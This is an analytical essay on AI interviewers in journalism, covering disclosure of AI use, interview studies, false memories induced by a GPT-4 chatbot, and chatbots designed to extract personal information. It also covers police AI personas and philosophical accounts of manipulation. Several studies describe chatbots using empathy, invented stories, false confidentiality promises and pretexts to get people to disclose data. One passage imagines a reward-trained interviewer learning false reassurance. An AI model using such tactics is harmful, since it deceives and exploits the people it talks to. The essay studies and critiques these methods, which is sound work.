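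This is a chain of inferences, and Landymore calls the links to OpenAI circumstantial in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*. Leading the Future's reply, quoted by Obsolete, supports part of the chain. The group said it had not known about the platform, that a "third-party vendor" seemed to have used it, and that it had stopped working with the vendor. It didn't name the vendor or the site's owner. OpenAI has said that it has no corporate affiliation with the group and hasn't funded it, and that Brockman's support is personal. Acutus published nothing new between Johnston's article and Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm*.

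By contrast, Merket puts his own name on every RuntimeWire story because he answers for it. Emilio Salmeri, who publishes the fully automated Italian site Redazione Zero, doesn't approve stories in advance but told Kahn that he bears the consequences. A person who takes responsibility matters even more to a confidential source than to a reader. A language model can write a promise to protect the engineer's name, but if a court demands the name, a person has to decide whether to refuse.

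### What an AI notice does to trust

An honest agent would give an *AI notice*, telling people that the interviewer is a machine, and it may have a duty to do so whatever the effect on trust. Pachal argues that the notice won't help it get interviews, citing 13 experiments at the University of Arizona with more than 5,000 participants. People who admitted using AI were trusted less in many settings, even when they had only used it for a scheduling email. They were still trusted less when they added that a human had reviewed the work.

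Those experiments were about people who use AI as a tool, so they apply more directly to the reporter's letter than to a machine interviewer. If he says in the letter that a chatbot helped him write it, the engineer may trust him less. But hiding the chatbot's help is also risky. Schilke and Reimann, who report the experiments in *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), found that people lost even more trust when somebody else exposed their use of AI.

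People don't always avoid an interviewer that they know is a machine. In a large hiring experiment, 78% of applicants who could choose between a human recruiter and an AI one picked the AI (Fortune, 2025). These applicants wanted a job, so they expected to gain from talking to either interviewer. The companies that Winnie wrote to had no such reason to talk. The effect of a notice that the interviewer is a machine probably depends heavily on what people hope to get from the conversation, and no experiment seems to have tested such a notice on sources whom a journalist has asked for an interview.

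### What willing people tell a machine

Researchers have had far more success than Winnie, because their participants have already agreed to take part. For *Conducting Qualitative Interviews with AI* (2023), Chopra and Haaland had a language model interview nearly 400 people about why they didn't own shares. The interviews gave a fuller picture of people's reasons than a single open survey question, and most participants said they would rather talk to the AI than to a human interviewer.

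*Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2024) presents a free system for such interviews. Sociologists who read the transcripts judged the AI about as good as an average human expert interviewing by text chat. People wrote more than twice as much for the AI as in ordinary text boxes. In a much smaller study, *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2024), Wuttke and colleagues randomly assigned university students to a human or an AI interviewer. Both asked the same questions about politics and got answers of similar quality.

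These results show that a machine can keep a willing person talking. The stated preferences for AI are less informative, because people who dislike the idea of a machine interviewer can decline to take part or leave early.

Some participants tell a machine things they hide from colleagues. In December 2025, Anthropic published the results of 1,250 interviews about AI at work, in which its model Claude asked the questions. Among the general workforce, 69% mentioned the social stigma of using AI. One fact-checker had said nothing when a colleague said they hated AI, and had told nobody at work about using AI. But the fact-checker was talking to researchers who had no reason to tell the employer, whereas the engineer's information is valuable to the reporter only if he can publish it.

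The hiring experiment is the largest test of a machine against human interviewers. A staffing company, PSG Global Solutions, asked the economist Brian Jabarian to evaluate its AI recruiter, Anna. According to Fast Company Middle East, Jabarian received no funding from PSG. He and Luca Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to a human interviewer, to Anna, or to a choice between the two (*Voice AI in Firms*, 2025). Human recruiters then read or listened to the interviews and made all the hiring decisions.

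Applicants whom Anna interviewed were 12% more likely to get an offer. Their transcripts also contained more information relevant to hiring. About 5% ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine, so most accepted Anna even when they had no choice.

The extra information in this experiment was mostly the kind that job applicants wanted the recruiter to have, rather than things they hold back, such as why they left their last job. This shows that Anna was good at giving people a chance to present themselves, which is closer to helping a poor explainer than to persuading a reluctant source.

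### When nobody seems to be listening

A machine may have an advantage when a source is ashamed. For *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Lucas, Gratch and colleagues had people talk about their mental health with an animated interviewer. They told some participants that a person was controlling it and others that it was automatic. Those who thought it was automatic reported less fear of revealing things about themselves and made less effort to look good. They also showed more sadness, and observers rated them as more willing to open up.

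Since the interviewer looked the same either way, the difference seems to come from people's belief that no human was listening. That fits the idea that a source weighs gains and losses separately for each piece of information, because she has less to lose by admitting something embarrassing if nobody is there to judge her.

The engineer is ashamed of having signed the launch form, and she might find it easier to admit it to a machine. But she is also afraid that her manager will fire her, and talking to a machine doesn't reduce that risk. It could increase the risk, because a conversation with an AI interviewer usually leaves a complete transcript, possibly on another company's servers, whereas the reporter can choose not to write down a detail that would identify the engineer.

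The effect may also disappear when someone is going to read the answers. A newspaper's agent would have to tell the source that the reporter and an editor will see what she says, and that some of it may appear in print. She would then know that people could judge her for her answers, even though the machine can't.

People can also be uncomfortable with a machine without telling it, as many were in the research interviews by Ivey and colleagues. An interviewer that reads only the transcript could mistake their silence for consent.

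### What an hour of answers leaves out

People can talk willingly and at length without revealing what an interviewer wants to know. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) tested whether a model could predict a person's choices from an interview. A language model interviewed 46 adults, who typed their answers for about an hour. It asked each person ten open questions on psychological themes, then three to five follow-ups based on their answers.

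The participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas between competing values or obligations. The researchers gave GPT-5 different parts of each person's interview and had it predict that person's answers.

| What the prediction was based on | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No information about the person | 39.2% |
| The most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% |
| Answers to the ten open questions | 39.5% |
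| The whole interview | 40.0% |
| The interviewer's summary | 38.8% |

An hour of conversation with a person therefore gave no better results than knowing nothing about them. The margins of error are consistent with an improvement of about three percentage points, but not with a large one.

Follow-up questions written for each person were no better than fixed ones. Twenty-six participants also answered four questions that were the same for everyone. Predictions were 40.2% accurate with the personal follow-ups and 39.4% with the fixed questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

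The researchers had another model examine GPT-5's mistakes on the multiple-choice dilemmas. For 85% of the mistakes, that model found nothing in the interview that distinguished the person's choice from the other options. So most of the mistakes came from missing information in the interviews rather than from GPT-5 overlooking a clue.

The interviews did contain clues about personality. The researchers let GPT-5 make two guesses at each person's type on the MBTI, a popular test that sorts people into 16 types, and the interviews raised its success rate from 33% to 54%. The interview questions covered general psychological themes, which may be why the answers revealed more about personality than about particular decisions.

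This matters for anyone hoping to build realistic simulated sources from interviews with real people. Deciding whether to tell a reporter about the cancelled tests means choosing between competing obligations, like the dilemmas in the study. A model given an hour of the engineer's life story might imitate her way of talking well but fail to predict whether she would return the call. Likewise, the reporter should ask her directly about the launch rather than infer from her general values what she would have done.

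### Accurate answers and planted ones

Job interviews provide weak evidence about whether people answer a machine accurately. Jabarian and Henkel found that 18% more of the applicants interviewed by the machine, Anna, started work and 17% more were still there after 30 days. If Anna had only helped unsuitable people sound better, more of the extra recruits might have left quickly. But an applicant can exaggerate and still be able to answer customers' calls, so the figures don't show that the answers were true.

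Anthropic's interviews give a more direct reason for caution. About 65% of participants said that AI mainly helped them with their work, and 35% that it mainly did tasks for them. In the company's records of how people use Claude, the shares were almost even, at 47% and 49%. This gap could exist without anyone lying. The records covered different people and other kinds of use, and participants may have edited the model's work after the chat ended or preferred to describe themselves as being in charge.

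An interviewer can also change what a person remembers. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews*. They showed 200 people a short security-camera video of a robbery, then divided them into four groups. One answered a written survey, one answered a scripted chatbot, one talked with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4, and the fourth did none of these.

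Five of the 25 questions the interviewed groups answered were misleading. One asked about a security camera near where the robbers had parked their car, although they had arrived on foot. If a participant accepted the false detail, the GPT-4 chatbot confirmed the answer and elaborated on it.

People who talked with that chatbot formed more than three times as many false memories as people who had no interview, and about 1.7 times as many as people who answered the survey. The chatbot misled them on about 36% of the relevant answers. A week later, they still had as many false memories, and they were still more confident in them than people who had no interview were in theirs.

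The researchers had instructed the chatbot to agree, so the experiment doesn't show how often an ordinary AI interviewer would do this. But a developer who wants a friendly interviewer could produce something similar by accident. A system that adds more acknowledgements to get people talking can respond to how a witness felt, as in "I see, that sounds scary." It should avoid confirming what the witness says, as in "Yes, the camera by the car must have caught everything," because it has no way of knowing whether that is right.

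Later work suggests that conversation makes false details especially convincing. In *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 180 people read articles. Some then read a summary, and others discussed the article with a chatbot. Some summaries and chatbots included false details, and the misleading chatbot caused more false memories than the misleading summary.

A reporter who asks leading questions can plant false memories too, but a machine could spread the error further by asking every witness the same badly written question. Suppose the reporter sent an agent to all four people who knew about the cancelled tests, and it asked each of them about "the meeting where your manager cancelled the tests". They might all remember a meeting, even if there wasn't one. The reporter would then think four people had confirmed the meeting, when the idea had come only from his prompt.

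### Volunteers in place of reluctant sources

Volunteers are good enough for testing some parts of the job, such as whether a machine asks clear questions, notices vague answers, covers its topics and avoids suggesting answers. An interviewer that fails at these with a friendly student is unlikely to do better with the engineer. False memories may be a bigger danger with laboratory volunteers than with a guarded source, who has reason to distrust every suggestion. But a frightened source might agree just to end the conversation.

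Studies of volunteers can't show whether a reluctant source would agree to be interviewed, because everyone in them has already agreed to take part. They are also a poor guide to how much such a source would reveal, because most volunteers lose nothing by answering and researchers usually promise not to publish their names. Participants in a trial of chatbots designed to extract personal information were more like reluctant sources, because they had some to protect, but they too had signed up to chat.

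The first step wouldn't be difficult to test. A newspaper that was already contacting former employees of several companies could send half of them a letter from a reporter and the other half the same letter offering an interview with the newspaper's AI agent, with an AI notice and the reporter's phone number. Comparing the number of replies would show whether people avoid the machine, and the number who phoned the reporter instead would show whether they objected to the story or only to the interviewer. The engineer is the reporter's only source, though, and he could lose her if an experiment failed, so he should write to her himself.

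## Chatbots designed to extract personal information

The engineer might tell a chatbot a great deal if she started the conversation herself. Suppose that before calling the reporter back, she asks a free career-advice chatbot what to do. To get useful advice, she explains without any persuasion that her manager cancelled the last tests, that she signed the launch form anyway and that a newspaper has written to her. If the chatbot's developer wants to know more, the chatbot only has to ask which company she works for.

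Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, built chatbots to extract personal information and tested them in a randomised trial. They recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and told them only that the study was about the experience of using a chatbot. Each person talked with one chatbot about any subject they liked and then filled in a questionnaire. The researchers explained the real purpose afterwards and let people withdraw their data. After excluding people who answered carelessly or hardly chatted, they had 502 participants.

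The researchers gave the chatbots four kinds of instructions. The ordinary chatbots had no special aim. The direct ones asked openly for personal information, and the help-first ones answered the user's question before asking. The reciprocal ones also helped first, and they responded with empathy, told short stories about other people and promised confidentiality.

Each kind of chatbot ran on three language models that anyone can download, for a total of twelve chatbots. Two of the models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, were small, and the third, Llama 3 70B, was much larger. The numbers before the "B" give each model's size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

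### What people gave away

A program searched the conversations for 103 kinds of personal information, from names to credit card numbers. Its results matched a human coder's well, with an agreement score of 0.82 out of 1.

| Chatbot | Information obtained | Conversations in which people showed discomfort | Trust | People caught giving false details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Almost none | – | – | 3 |
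| Direct | Most, level with help-first | 33.6% | Lower than ordinary and reciprocal | 16 |
| Help-first | Most, level with direct | 19% | Lower than ordinary | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Less than direct or help-first, more than ordinary | None reported | No clear difference from ordinary | 4 |

The reciprocal chatbots obtained less personal information than the other two malicious kinds. In their abstract, the researchers still call the social strategies the most effective, which is true only if effectiveness includes going unnoticed.

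Most of the information was not very sensitive. People most often gave their age, hobbies and country, followed by gender, nationality and job title. They mentioned health problems and income less often. Some also revealed things about friends and relatives, who had no say in whether that information was shared.

The researchers don't report how many people refused outright. With the larger model, people answered 84% of the help-first chatbot's requests and 88% of the reciprocal chatbot's.

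For comparison, the researchers offered 50 other people an optional form before a chat, promising a more personal experience if they filled it in. Only 12 entered anything, and the three who completed every box gave false information. With the larger model, 39 of 40 people told the help-first chatbot something personal, and 40 of 43 told the reciprocal one. The comparison slightly favors the chatbots, because the form had a button to skip it, whereas ignoring a question in a conversation feels rude. The chatbots could also ask about anything, while the form mostly listed fixed items such as income and religion.

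Lying was a common form of self-defence. One participant gave a name and added that it was "fictitious for safety reasons", and others offered an age range or "a small city". The researchers compared a sample of conversations with participants' Prolific profiles and confirmed the 40 cases of false details in the table. They checked people who had admitted to lying separately from people who hadn't, so the 40 cases show where lying was concentrated but not how common it was.

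The reciprocal chatbots therefore obtained less information than the direct ones, but a larger share of it was probably true. Nobody could check most of the answers, so it is unknown whether the reciprocal chatbots obtained more true facts in total. A criminal who wants a real address might prefer the reciprocal version, while an advertiser who can tolerate errors might not.

### Why the reciprocal version caused so little alarm

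The researchers read the conversations and found no significant difference in how often the three malicious kinds of chatbot asked for personal information. The reciprocal chatbots seem to have differed in how their requests fitted the conversation.

One participant told a help-first chatbot that they wanted to change jobs, and mentioned low pay and awkward relations with colleagues. The chatbot asked about the colleagues, then asked for the participant's name and age. The participant had expected questions about skills, and had to repeat the original request. Another participant asked a reciprocal chatbot for honeymoon advice, and it asked how the couple had met. The participant said that they had met at 16 and would marry at the beach in August, and that the participant's mother was against it. Those details are more private than a first name, but the question sounded like ordinary interest.

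Neequaye and colleagues' theory of gains and losses helps explain the difference. The reciprocal chatbots made the gain easy to see, since an answer brought sympathy and better advice. They also kept the loss out of sight, since people who don't know that a stranger is collecting their answers have little reason to weigh the danger. A direct chatbot draws attention to the danger every time it asks for something it doesn't need. One participant who used one felt "like I was being interrogated".

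The trial can't show which part of the reciprocal approach mattered most, because the chatbots combined empathy, stories and promises. Relevant questions may account for much of the effect, since attention also seemed to matter more than friendliness in the police handlers' calls. A few participants found the stories inauthentic coming from a machine, and one objected, "You don't need it. You're just an AI."

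Model size mattered less than the instructions. The larger Llama model obtained more information than either of the small models, though its lead over the smaller Llama was only just statistically significant. People were more likely to say that it asked for too much, probably because it asked several questions at once, but they didn't consider it riskier or less trustworthy. Mistral obtained the least information, at least partly because it tended to ask for personal information in the first two or three exchanges, then stop following its instructions and only answer questions.

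### Going after particular facts

The chatbots in that trial took whatever personal information people offered. *Power of Words* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) instead tested chatbots that sought a particular kind, such as financial or medical details, while helping with something else. The participants were 84 real people in China, mostly university students, who knew only that the study was about their experience with chatbots. Each had nine conversations about study, work or everyday life.

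The main, adaptive version estimated from the conversation how willing and able the person was to share, then chose one of four approaches. These ranged from leading up to a subject gradually to giving a false reason for asking. It also reworded its requests to make them less noticeable. Other versions used one fixed approach or picked one at random. A comparison version had the same hidden aim and reworded its requests in the same way, but used none of the four approaches.

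The adaptive version obtained the targeted kind of information in 73.3% of conversations. Picking an approach at random succeeded in 56.8%, and the fixed approaches succeeded in 46.2% to 63.3%. The comparison version succeeded in 32.7%.

The gap between the adaptive and random versions is interesting because research on tailoring has rarely measured disclosure. It suggests that adapting to a person's present state can draw out more information, though it isn't evidence about adapting to personality. But the researchers divided 84 people among fourteen combinations of approach and aim, or about six people each, so one or two unusually private students could have changed the result. The adaptive version also barely beat two of the fixed approaches on another measure, the average number of wanted items per conversation (1.02 against 0.96).

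The headline figure is also questionable. Zhang and colleagues report that their approaches increased success by 205%, from 20.2% of conversations to 61.7%, but they don't explain why the comparison version scores 20.2% here and 32.7% elsewhere. Comparing the average of the six separate success rates with 32.7% gives an increase of about 75%.

One approach, mentioning what other people do, reportedly succeeded in 53.5% of conversations but obtained only 0.31 wanted items per conversation. If success meant obtaining at least one wanted item, the average would have to be above 0.5, so either the two figures measure different things or one is wrong.

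Chatbots that wanted facts about people's lifestyles almost always obtained them, but chatbots that wanted authenticating information, the kind that can prove someone's identity, succeeded in 43.7% of conversations. Chatbots with no particular target never obtained any authenticating information. One student who wanted help studying for exams gave a phone number after the chatbot offered a made-up reminder service. Another participant refused to share a work password because it was "against company policy".

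The researchers counted what people said without checking whether it was true, although participants confirmed afterwards that they had used genuine information. The claim that people failed to detect the manipulation rests largely on questionnaires about trust, effort and satisfaction, in which the adaptive chatbot did as well as the comparison version or better. This weakens the claim, because a satisfied person may still have noticed an odd question. Some participants complained that the chatbots wandered off topic, though one found the chatbot so enthusiastic that it was hard to refuse.

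The study also doesn't show that a small model can do all of this, because GPT-4o wrote every reply. The researchers used three models of different sizes to assess people and choose an approach, and found no clear difference between them. The trial by Zhan and colleagues is better evidence on this point, because its chatbots ran entirely on small models.

### Undercover personas for the police

Some American police forces have paid for chatbots that hide both their purpose and the fact that they are machines. In April 2025, 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* described Overwatch, a product sold by the New York company Massive Blue. The reporters obtained contracts, presentations and internal messages through public records requests. According to these documents, Overwatch's personas talk to suspects by text message and on social media.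 Their intended targets included suspected drug and human traffickers, but also "college protesters" and "radicalized" political activists.

Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots*, a critical summary of the findings, describes personas including a shy 14-year-old boy with parents from Ecuador and a 25-year-old woman from Dearborn, Michigan, who had Yemeni parents and spoke Yemeni Arabic. According to Liberty Nation, a persona for approaching protesters was a lonely divorcee who liked baking and activism.

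Pinal County, Arizona, was one customer. Liberty Nation reports a $360,000 contract, funded by a state grant against human trafficking, while Criminal Legal News puts the spending at nearly half a million dollars. After using Overwatch for six months, the sheriff's office said it hadn't made any arrests, though it was following a lead in an arson case. When a county supervisor asked for an explanation of the programme, the chief deputy replied that the details were "essentially trade secrets". Massive Blue wouldn't say which forces used Overwatch or how many arrests it had contributed to.

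The personas may have obtained information even though they led to no known arrests, since police may collect intelligence for months before arresting anyone. But there appear to be no public figures on how many people the personas contacted, how many replied or what they revealed. The documents show what Massive Blue was selling but give no good reason to think it worked. Drug traffickers have more reason than most people to distrust a friendly stranger. The protesters may have been easier to get information from, which is worrying because protest is legal.

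In August 2026, WBUR's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (2026) covered a company that offers AI personas to police departments across the United States, and discussed whether the personas threaten the constitutional right to free speech. The published summary doesn't name the company, but it is probably Massive Blue, because the guest was Jason Koebler, a co-founder of 404 Media who had written about the subject for *Wired*.

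Bot Mutiny's *Livonia Police Used AI-Generated Teen Photo, Clearview AI and Flock in Sting* (2026) describes an operation that led to an arrest. Police in Livonia, Michigan, created a dating profile with an AI-generated photo of a teenage boy. A man contacted the profile, and police say he made plans to meet someone he believed was 15. AI supplied only the photo and an officer wrote the messages, so the case isn't evidence of whether a chatbot can get a suspect to talk.

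### Why small models were enough

GPT-4o obtained only about half of the information items in the simulated news interview, where the sources were designed to hold back. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B are much weaker models, but they got real people to talk about themselves. The two results don't conflict, because the tasks were very different.

Zhan and colleagues' participants had come for a chat or some advice and weren't guarding a secret, and telling a chatbot one's age or hobbies usually does no harm. Any personal fact also counted as a success, so a chatbot succeeded even if someone wouldn't say where they lived but mentioned that they liked swimming. An interviewer model in the news game, by contrast, had to find the particular facts on a list.

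Participants also didn't see the conversation as an interview. Someone asking for honeymoon advice is thinking about the honeymoon, whereas someone who takes a reporter's call knows the reporter wants information and can decide what to protect before saying anything. The participant who was asked for a work password did have a secret to guard, and refused to share it even though the chatbot had adapted its approach and offered a plausible reason for asking.

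This is why the engineer could be in more danger from the career-advice chatbot than from a skilled AI interviewer. She would refuse to tell an unknown interviewer about the cancelled tests, but she might tell the chatbot in her first message, because they are why she needs advice.

### Protecting users

Zhan and colleagues suggest warnings that show people what information a chatbot is collecting. *Power of Words* proposes one that appears when a chatbot keeps asking for sensitive details that its task doesn't require. Neither study tested a warning, but the trial gives some reason to doubt that awareness is enough to stop people from sharing. People noticed that the direct chatbots asked for too much, yet disclosed more to them than to the reciprocal ones. Many protected themselves by lying, and a good warning might encourage more people to do so.

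An alert about irrelevant questions would also miss the most deceptive chatbots, because their questions can be relevant to the task, as when a chatbot planning a honeymoon asks how the couple met. A warning after every personal question would catch that one, but it would also appear whenever an honest medical chatbot asked about symptoms, and people would soon learn to ignore it. To find out whether any warning helps, researchers could repeat the trial with the reciprocal chatbot, show the warning to half the participants and compare how many true facts each half revealed.

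Filtering software on the user's own device could replace names and other identifying details before a message leaves it, but the software would have to recognise personal information reliably. The program in the trial agreed well with a human coder, but an older tool that the researchers tried scored only 0.32. Even a good filter would miss facts that identify someone only in combination, such as a few career moves with dates, which can be enough to find a person online. If a filter deleted the engineer's name and her employer's, her manager would still recognise a story about cancelled payroll tests. The researchers had planned to publish their participants' conversations, but gave up because they couldn't anonymise them.

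*Audits.* Companies that host other people's chatbots could inspect them before and after publication. OpenAI's store alone had more than three million, and earlier research that Zhan and colleagues cite found that the company struggled to enforce its privacy rules there. Neither study tested an audit, but the trial's results suggest a method that might work. In about 85% of conversations, the ordinary chatbots rarely asked for personal information, while all three malicious kinds asked far more often. An auditor could therefore hold test conversations and count the requests. This could flag even the reciprocal chatbots, which users found almost as harmless as the ordinary ones.

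The auditor would then have to tell malicious chatbots from honest ones that need personal details, such as tax advisers. Test conversations would also have to be long enough to catch a chatbot that builds up to its questions. A platform can't audit a model that someone downloads and runs on a private website, as the researchers did on their university's computers. The three models' built-in safeguards didn't stop the researchers either.

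*Limits on questions.* A platform could bar a career-advice chatbot from asking for passwords, identity numbers or home addresses, and block the question if it asked anyway. The best evidence for a firm rule is the participant who refused to share the password because company policy forbade it, and so didn't have to judge whether the request was suspicious. That is only one person, and the rule applied to the user rather than the chatbot, but a similar rule for chatbots would be easy to test. It would work best for the few kinds of information that a chatbot hardly ever needs.

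Limiting a chatbot's questions does less to protect information that people volunteer. In *Power of Words*, people revealed facts about their lifestyles in more than three-quarters of conversations, whatever information the chatbot was seeking. The engineer mentions the cancelled tests and the signature in her first message, before the chatbot has asked anything. A limit on what the developer may keep would matter more for her. She could also ask the chatbot how confidential sources usually protect themselves, without mentioning the payroll system.

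## Telling acceptable persuasion from manipulation

A career-advice chatbot could get the engineer's story without threatening her or lying to her. If it asks where she works because its developer wants to sell the answer, most people would still say it manipulated her, though they might disagree about why. The reason it counts as manipulation matters to the reporter too, since he also wants her information and tries to put her at ease.

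The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives ten examples of manipulation, all tactics someone might use when another person won't listen to their reasons. They include charming the other person, nagging them, making them feel guilty, exaggerating the advantages of the preferred option, and sulking until they give in. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, these tactics have in common.

### What makes influence manipulative

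One common definition of manipulation, as influence that bypasses reason, would exclude all ten of Irving's tactics, because Tonya thinks about what he says and does. It would apply most clearly to subliminal advertising, if that worked as well as people imagine. Massimo Renzo avoids this problem by arguing that manipulators use a person's reasoning while deliberately interfering with her attempts to respond to the reasons she has. For example, if the reporter falsely told the engineer that her colleagues were blaming her, she might sensibly decide, based on that claim, to give an interview. Accounts like Renzo's still have to explain which reasons count, since the engineer has reasons both to protect her job and to help the people who went unpaid.

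Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This fits the career-advice chatbot, whose question about her employer looks like part of the service. It doesn't fit nagging or guilt trips, which people easily notice. Radim Belohrad replies that manipulators hide their intentions, even when the influence is obvious. But a teenager who nags for a new phone isn't hiding the influence or the intention.

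Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery. Claudia Mills says that a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, knowing that they are bad. Robert Noggle extended the idea to feelings and attention, so that making someone feel more guilt than the situation warrants is also a trick. Peer pressure and emotional blackmail are difficult for this account, because the target often knows what is going on. Noggle now argues that they work by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which he counts as a mistake, like a false belief. That seems right about someone who gives in to nagging and regrets it, but less so about someone who correctly works out that answering is the quickest way to get rid of the caller.

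Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, writing about medical consent, placed manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion. In their example, a patient agrees to take a drug because the doctor has made it clear that a refusal would be upsetting. The patient could say no, but it would be awkward. Most philosophers who write about manipulative pressure accept that a trick can work without any pressure, and say only that pressure is one way to manipulate people. In 1978, Joel Rudinow proposed a definition that covers both tricks and pressure, in which manipulators either deceive people or play on a supposed weakness.

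Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition of manipulation will work, because influence shades gradually from innocent to manipulative. Anne Barnhill suggests that in practical cases, agreeing on a definition often matters less than finding what about the influence led to the complaint and asking whether that is a problem. An interviewer can do this without first defining manipulation.

### Questions to ask about a tactic

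An interviewer can use each account to check for manipulation. Using the trickery account, for example, the interviewer can check whether a statement is true and whether it leaves a true impression.

If manipulation is hidden influence, one way to test a tactic is to imagine the interviewer explaining it aloud. Saying "I asked about your dog because people find it easier to talk after some small talk" would be slightly embarrassing but harmless. If an interviewer using one of the tactics from the Scharff experiments said "I looked bored just now so that you wouldn't notice what you'd told me", the interview would probably end.

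Checking whether a tactic would still work if the source knew about it doesn't rule out nagging, which works just as well when everyone knows about it. The interviewer should therefore also ask whether the source can refuse and what would happen to her if she did. An engineer can refuse if the reporter stops writing when she says no, but she can refuse only in theory if he keeps calling until she is exhausted.

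Rudinow's definition makes a source's weaknesses relevant. Any interviewer will notice that a source is frightened, and can either address the fear or exploit it. The reporter addressed the engineer's fear by asking what worried her and offering to look for a second source. He would have exploited it if he had falsely told her that the story would run the next day with or without her.

Whose interest the conversation serves also matters, but this alone rarely determines whether the persuasion is manipulative. The reporter wants a story, and the engineer knows it. That doesn't make his questions manipulative, because interviewers normally want something from the people they question. The chatbot is different because it presents itself as working for her.

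Some influence is unavoidable and has nothing to do with reasons. The reporter has to open with some question and speak in some tone of voice, and either may affect what the source says. But this doesn't make every choice of question or tone acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar excuse with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't help bumping into each other, but a man on his way to a job interview still may not shove a rival out of the door as it closes.

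### Reassurance, bluffing and praise

The table applies these questions to tactics that human and machine interviewers use. The last column assumes that the model talks to the source by itself on behalf of a newspaper.

| Tactic | From a reporter | From a model |
|---|---|---|
| "I will be as fair as possible" | Acceptable if he means it | Acceptable only about its own questions |
| "You won't get in trouble" | Unacceptable unless he knows it is true | Unacceptable unless the facts support it |
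| Acting as if it already knows | Acceptable if he does know | Acceptable if it has the evidence |
| Praise | Acceptable if true and relevant | Acceptable if true and relevant |
| Sympathy | Acceptable if sincere | Acceptable if it claims no feelings or experience |
| Promising confidentiality | Acceptable if he states the limits | Acceptable only when passing on someone else's promise |

"I will be as fair as possible" is a promise, so its value depends on who makes it. The reporter will write the story, and he can call the engineer to check a sentence or argue with an editor who wants a harsher headline. A model that hands over a transcript can't do any of this. But it could truthfully tell the engineer which reporter will write the story, and let her correct her answers before he sees them.

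The phrase "won't get in trouble" comes from one of two prompts that Spangher and colleagues wrote for their interviewer model. The more advanced prompt omits it and recommends emphasising an avoidant source's autonomy, but both prompts set the goal to "extract as much information from the interviewee as possible". The phrase is harmless in a game because the sources are simulated and have no jobs to lose. In a real product, a model following the prompt might say it to anyone who sounded nervous, whether or not it was true. Michael Klenk argues that this kind of indifference distinguishes manipulation, because manipulators don't care whether their methods give people a real reason to do what they want.

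Pretending to know something is harder to judge. The reporter has the launch form, so he can describe it and ask about the blank date. If he says "I know your manager cancelled the tests" when he only suspects it, he is bluffing, and the source loses the chance to decide whether to be the one who tells him. Holding back evidence for later is more acceptable, at least with her manager, who can expect it from a reporter. Spangher and colleagues recommend phrases such as "Our records indicate" for adversarial sources, but their interviewer model has no records, so in the game this could only be a bluff. A developer could prevent this by giving the model real documents and blocking references to any others.

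Praise can give a source a reason to answer, or it can take the place of one. Mills complains that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers". Another recommended phrase, "Your insights are valuable", seems to be such a lever if the interviewer says it before hearing any insights. "You were in the room when they chose the experts, so you can tell me who proposed it" is also flattering, but it gives the consultant a real reason to answer. A model can say this as honestly as a reporter can if it has evidence that the consultant was in the room.

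### Sympathy and promises from a machine

In a tip sheet for The Open Notebook, Katherine J. Wu advises reporters to remember to be human, including by gasping when something shocks them and expressing sympathy when a source describes something difficult. She says they can also mention details from their own lives, such as their parents' expectations or the family pet's antics, to show shy sources what sort of detail they want.

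A model has no parents or pets, so any story it tells about its own is invented. "I once had a manager like that" is a lie even if it makes the engineer feel better. "That sounds frightening" describes her situation and can be accurate whoever says it. "I'm so sorry" falls between the two. Nobody knows whether language models feel anything, but people also say it as a courtesy, and it probably won't mislead a source who has been told she is talking to an AI. If she hasn't been told, it helps persuade her that a person is listening.

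Training could encourage a model to express sympathy through false claims of shared experience. In the news game, a simulated source gives the top comfort rating only if the interviewer has, among other things, "connected" with it in ways it identifies with. An interviewer can easily connect by claiming a shared experience, and the scoring includes no check on whether the claim is true.

The difference between a reporter and a machine is clearest in promises of confidentiality. The Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ), a US association, says in its 2014 code that reporters should reserve anonymity for sources who may face harm and who have information that isn't available elsewhere. Reporters should also be cautious about making promises, and keep the ones they make. The engineer seems to qualify for anonymity, and the reporter can keep his promise by leaving out her name and, if necessary,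 defying a court.

A model has no control over who reads the transcript or how long the company stores it. If it tells a source "This stays between us", it makes a promise that only other people can keep, much as the reciprocal chatbots in the trial by Zhan and colleagues did. It could honestly say that the newspaper has agreed not to print the source's name, to let two named editors read the conversation, and to delete it after 30 days. All of that has to be true, and the source needs a person to call who can confirm it.

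Even a considerate offer can become pressure when a machine makes it. A reporter who says "If you're not comfortable now, I can come back later" has other work to do and can return only so often, but an agent can come back every day, to a thousand people at once, at almost no cost. The offer is honest only if the number of attempts is limited, and the source should be able to end them with one word.

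### Manipulation without a manipulator

Suppose a developer rewards an interviewer model for the number of facts it obtains, and the model learns to give false reassurance because this gets sources to share more. The developer never asked for lies, and it isn't clear that the model intends anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to classify such cases. One could call the false reassurance manipulation even if no one intended it, or deny that it is manipulation because intention is required. Sven Nyholm takes a middle position and calls such influence "manipulation-like".

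Another approach is to look at the conduct of the people who built the system. Marcia Baron argues that people can manipulate without intending harm or deception, if they want someone to do something and are reckless about how they bring it about. By that standard, a developer who rewards a model for obtaining disclosures and never checks how it obtains them has a weak claim to innocence. Reading a sample of the transcripts would reveal the model's false reassurances.

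The engineer loses her job either way, so the label makes little difference to her. It matters for deciding who should have prevented it.

### Malcolm's charge against journalists

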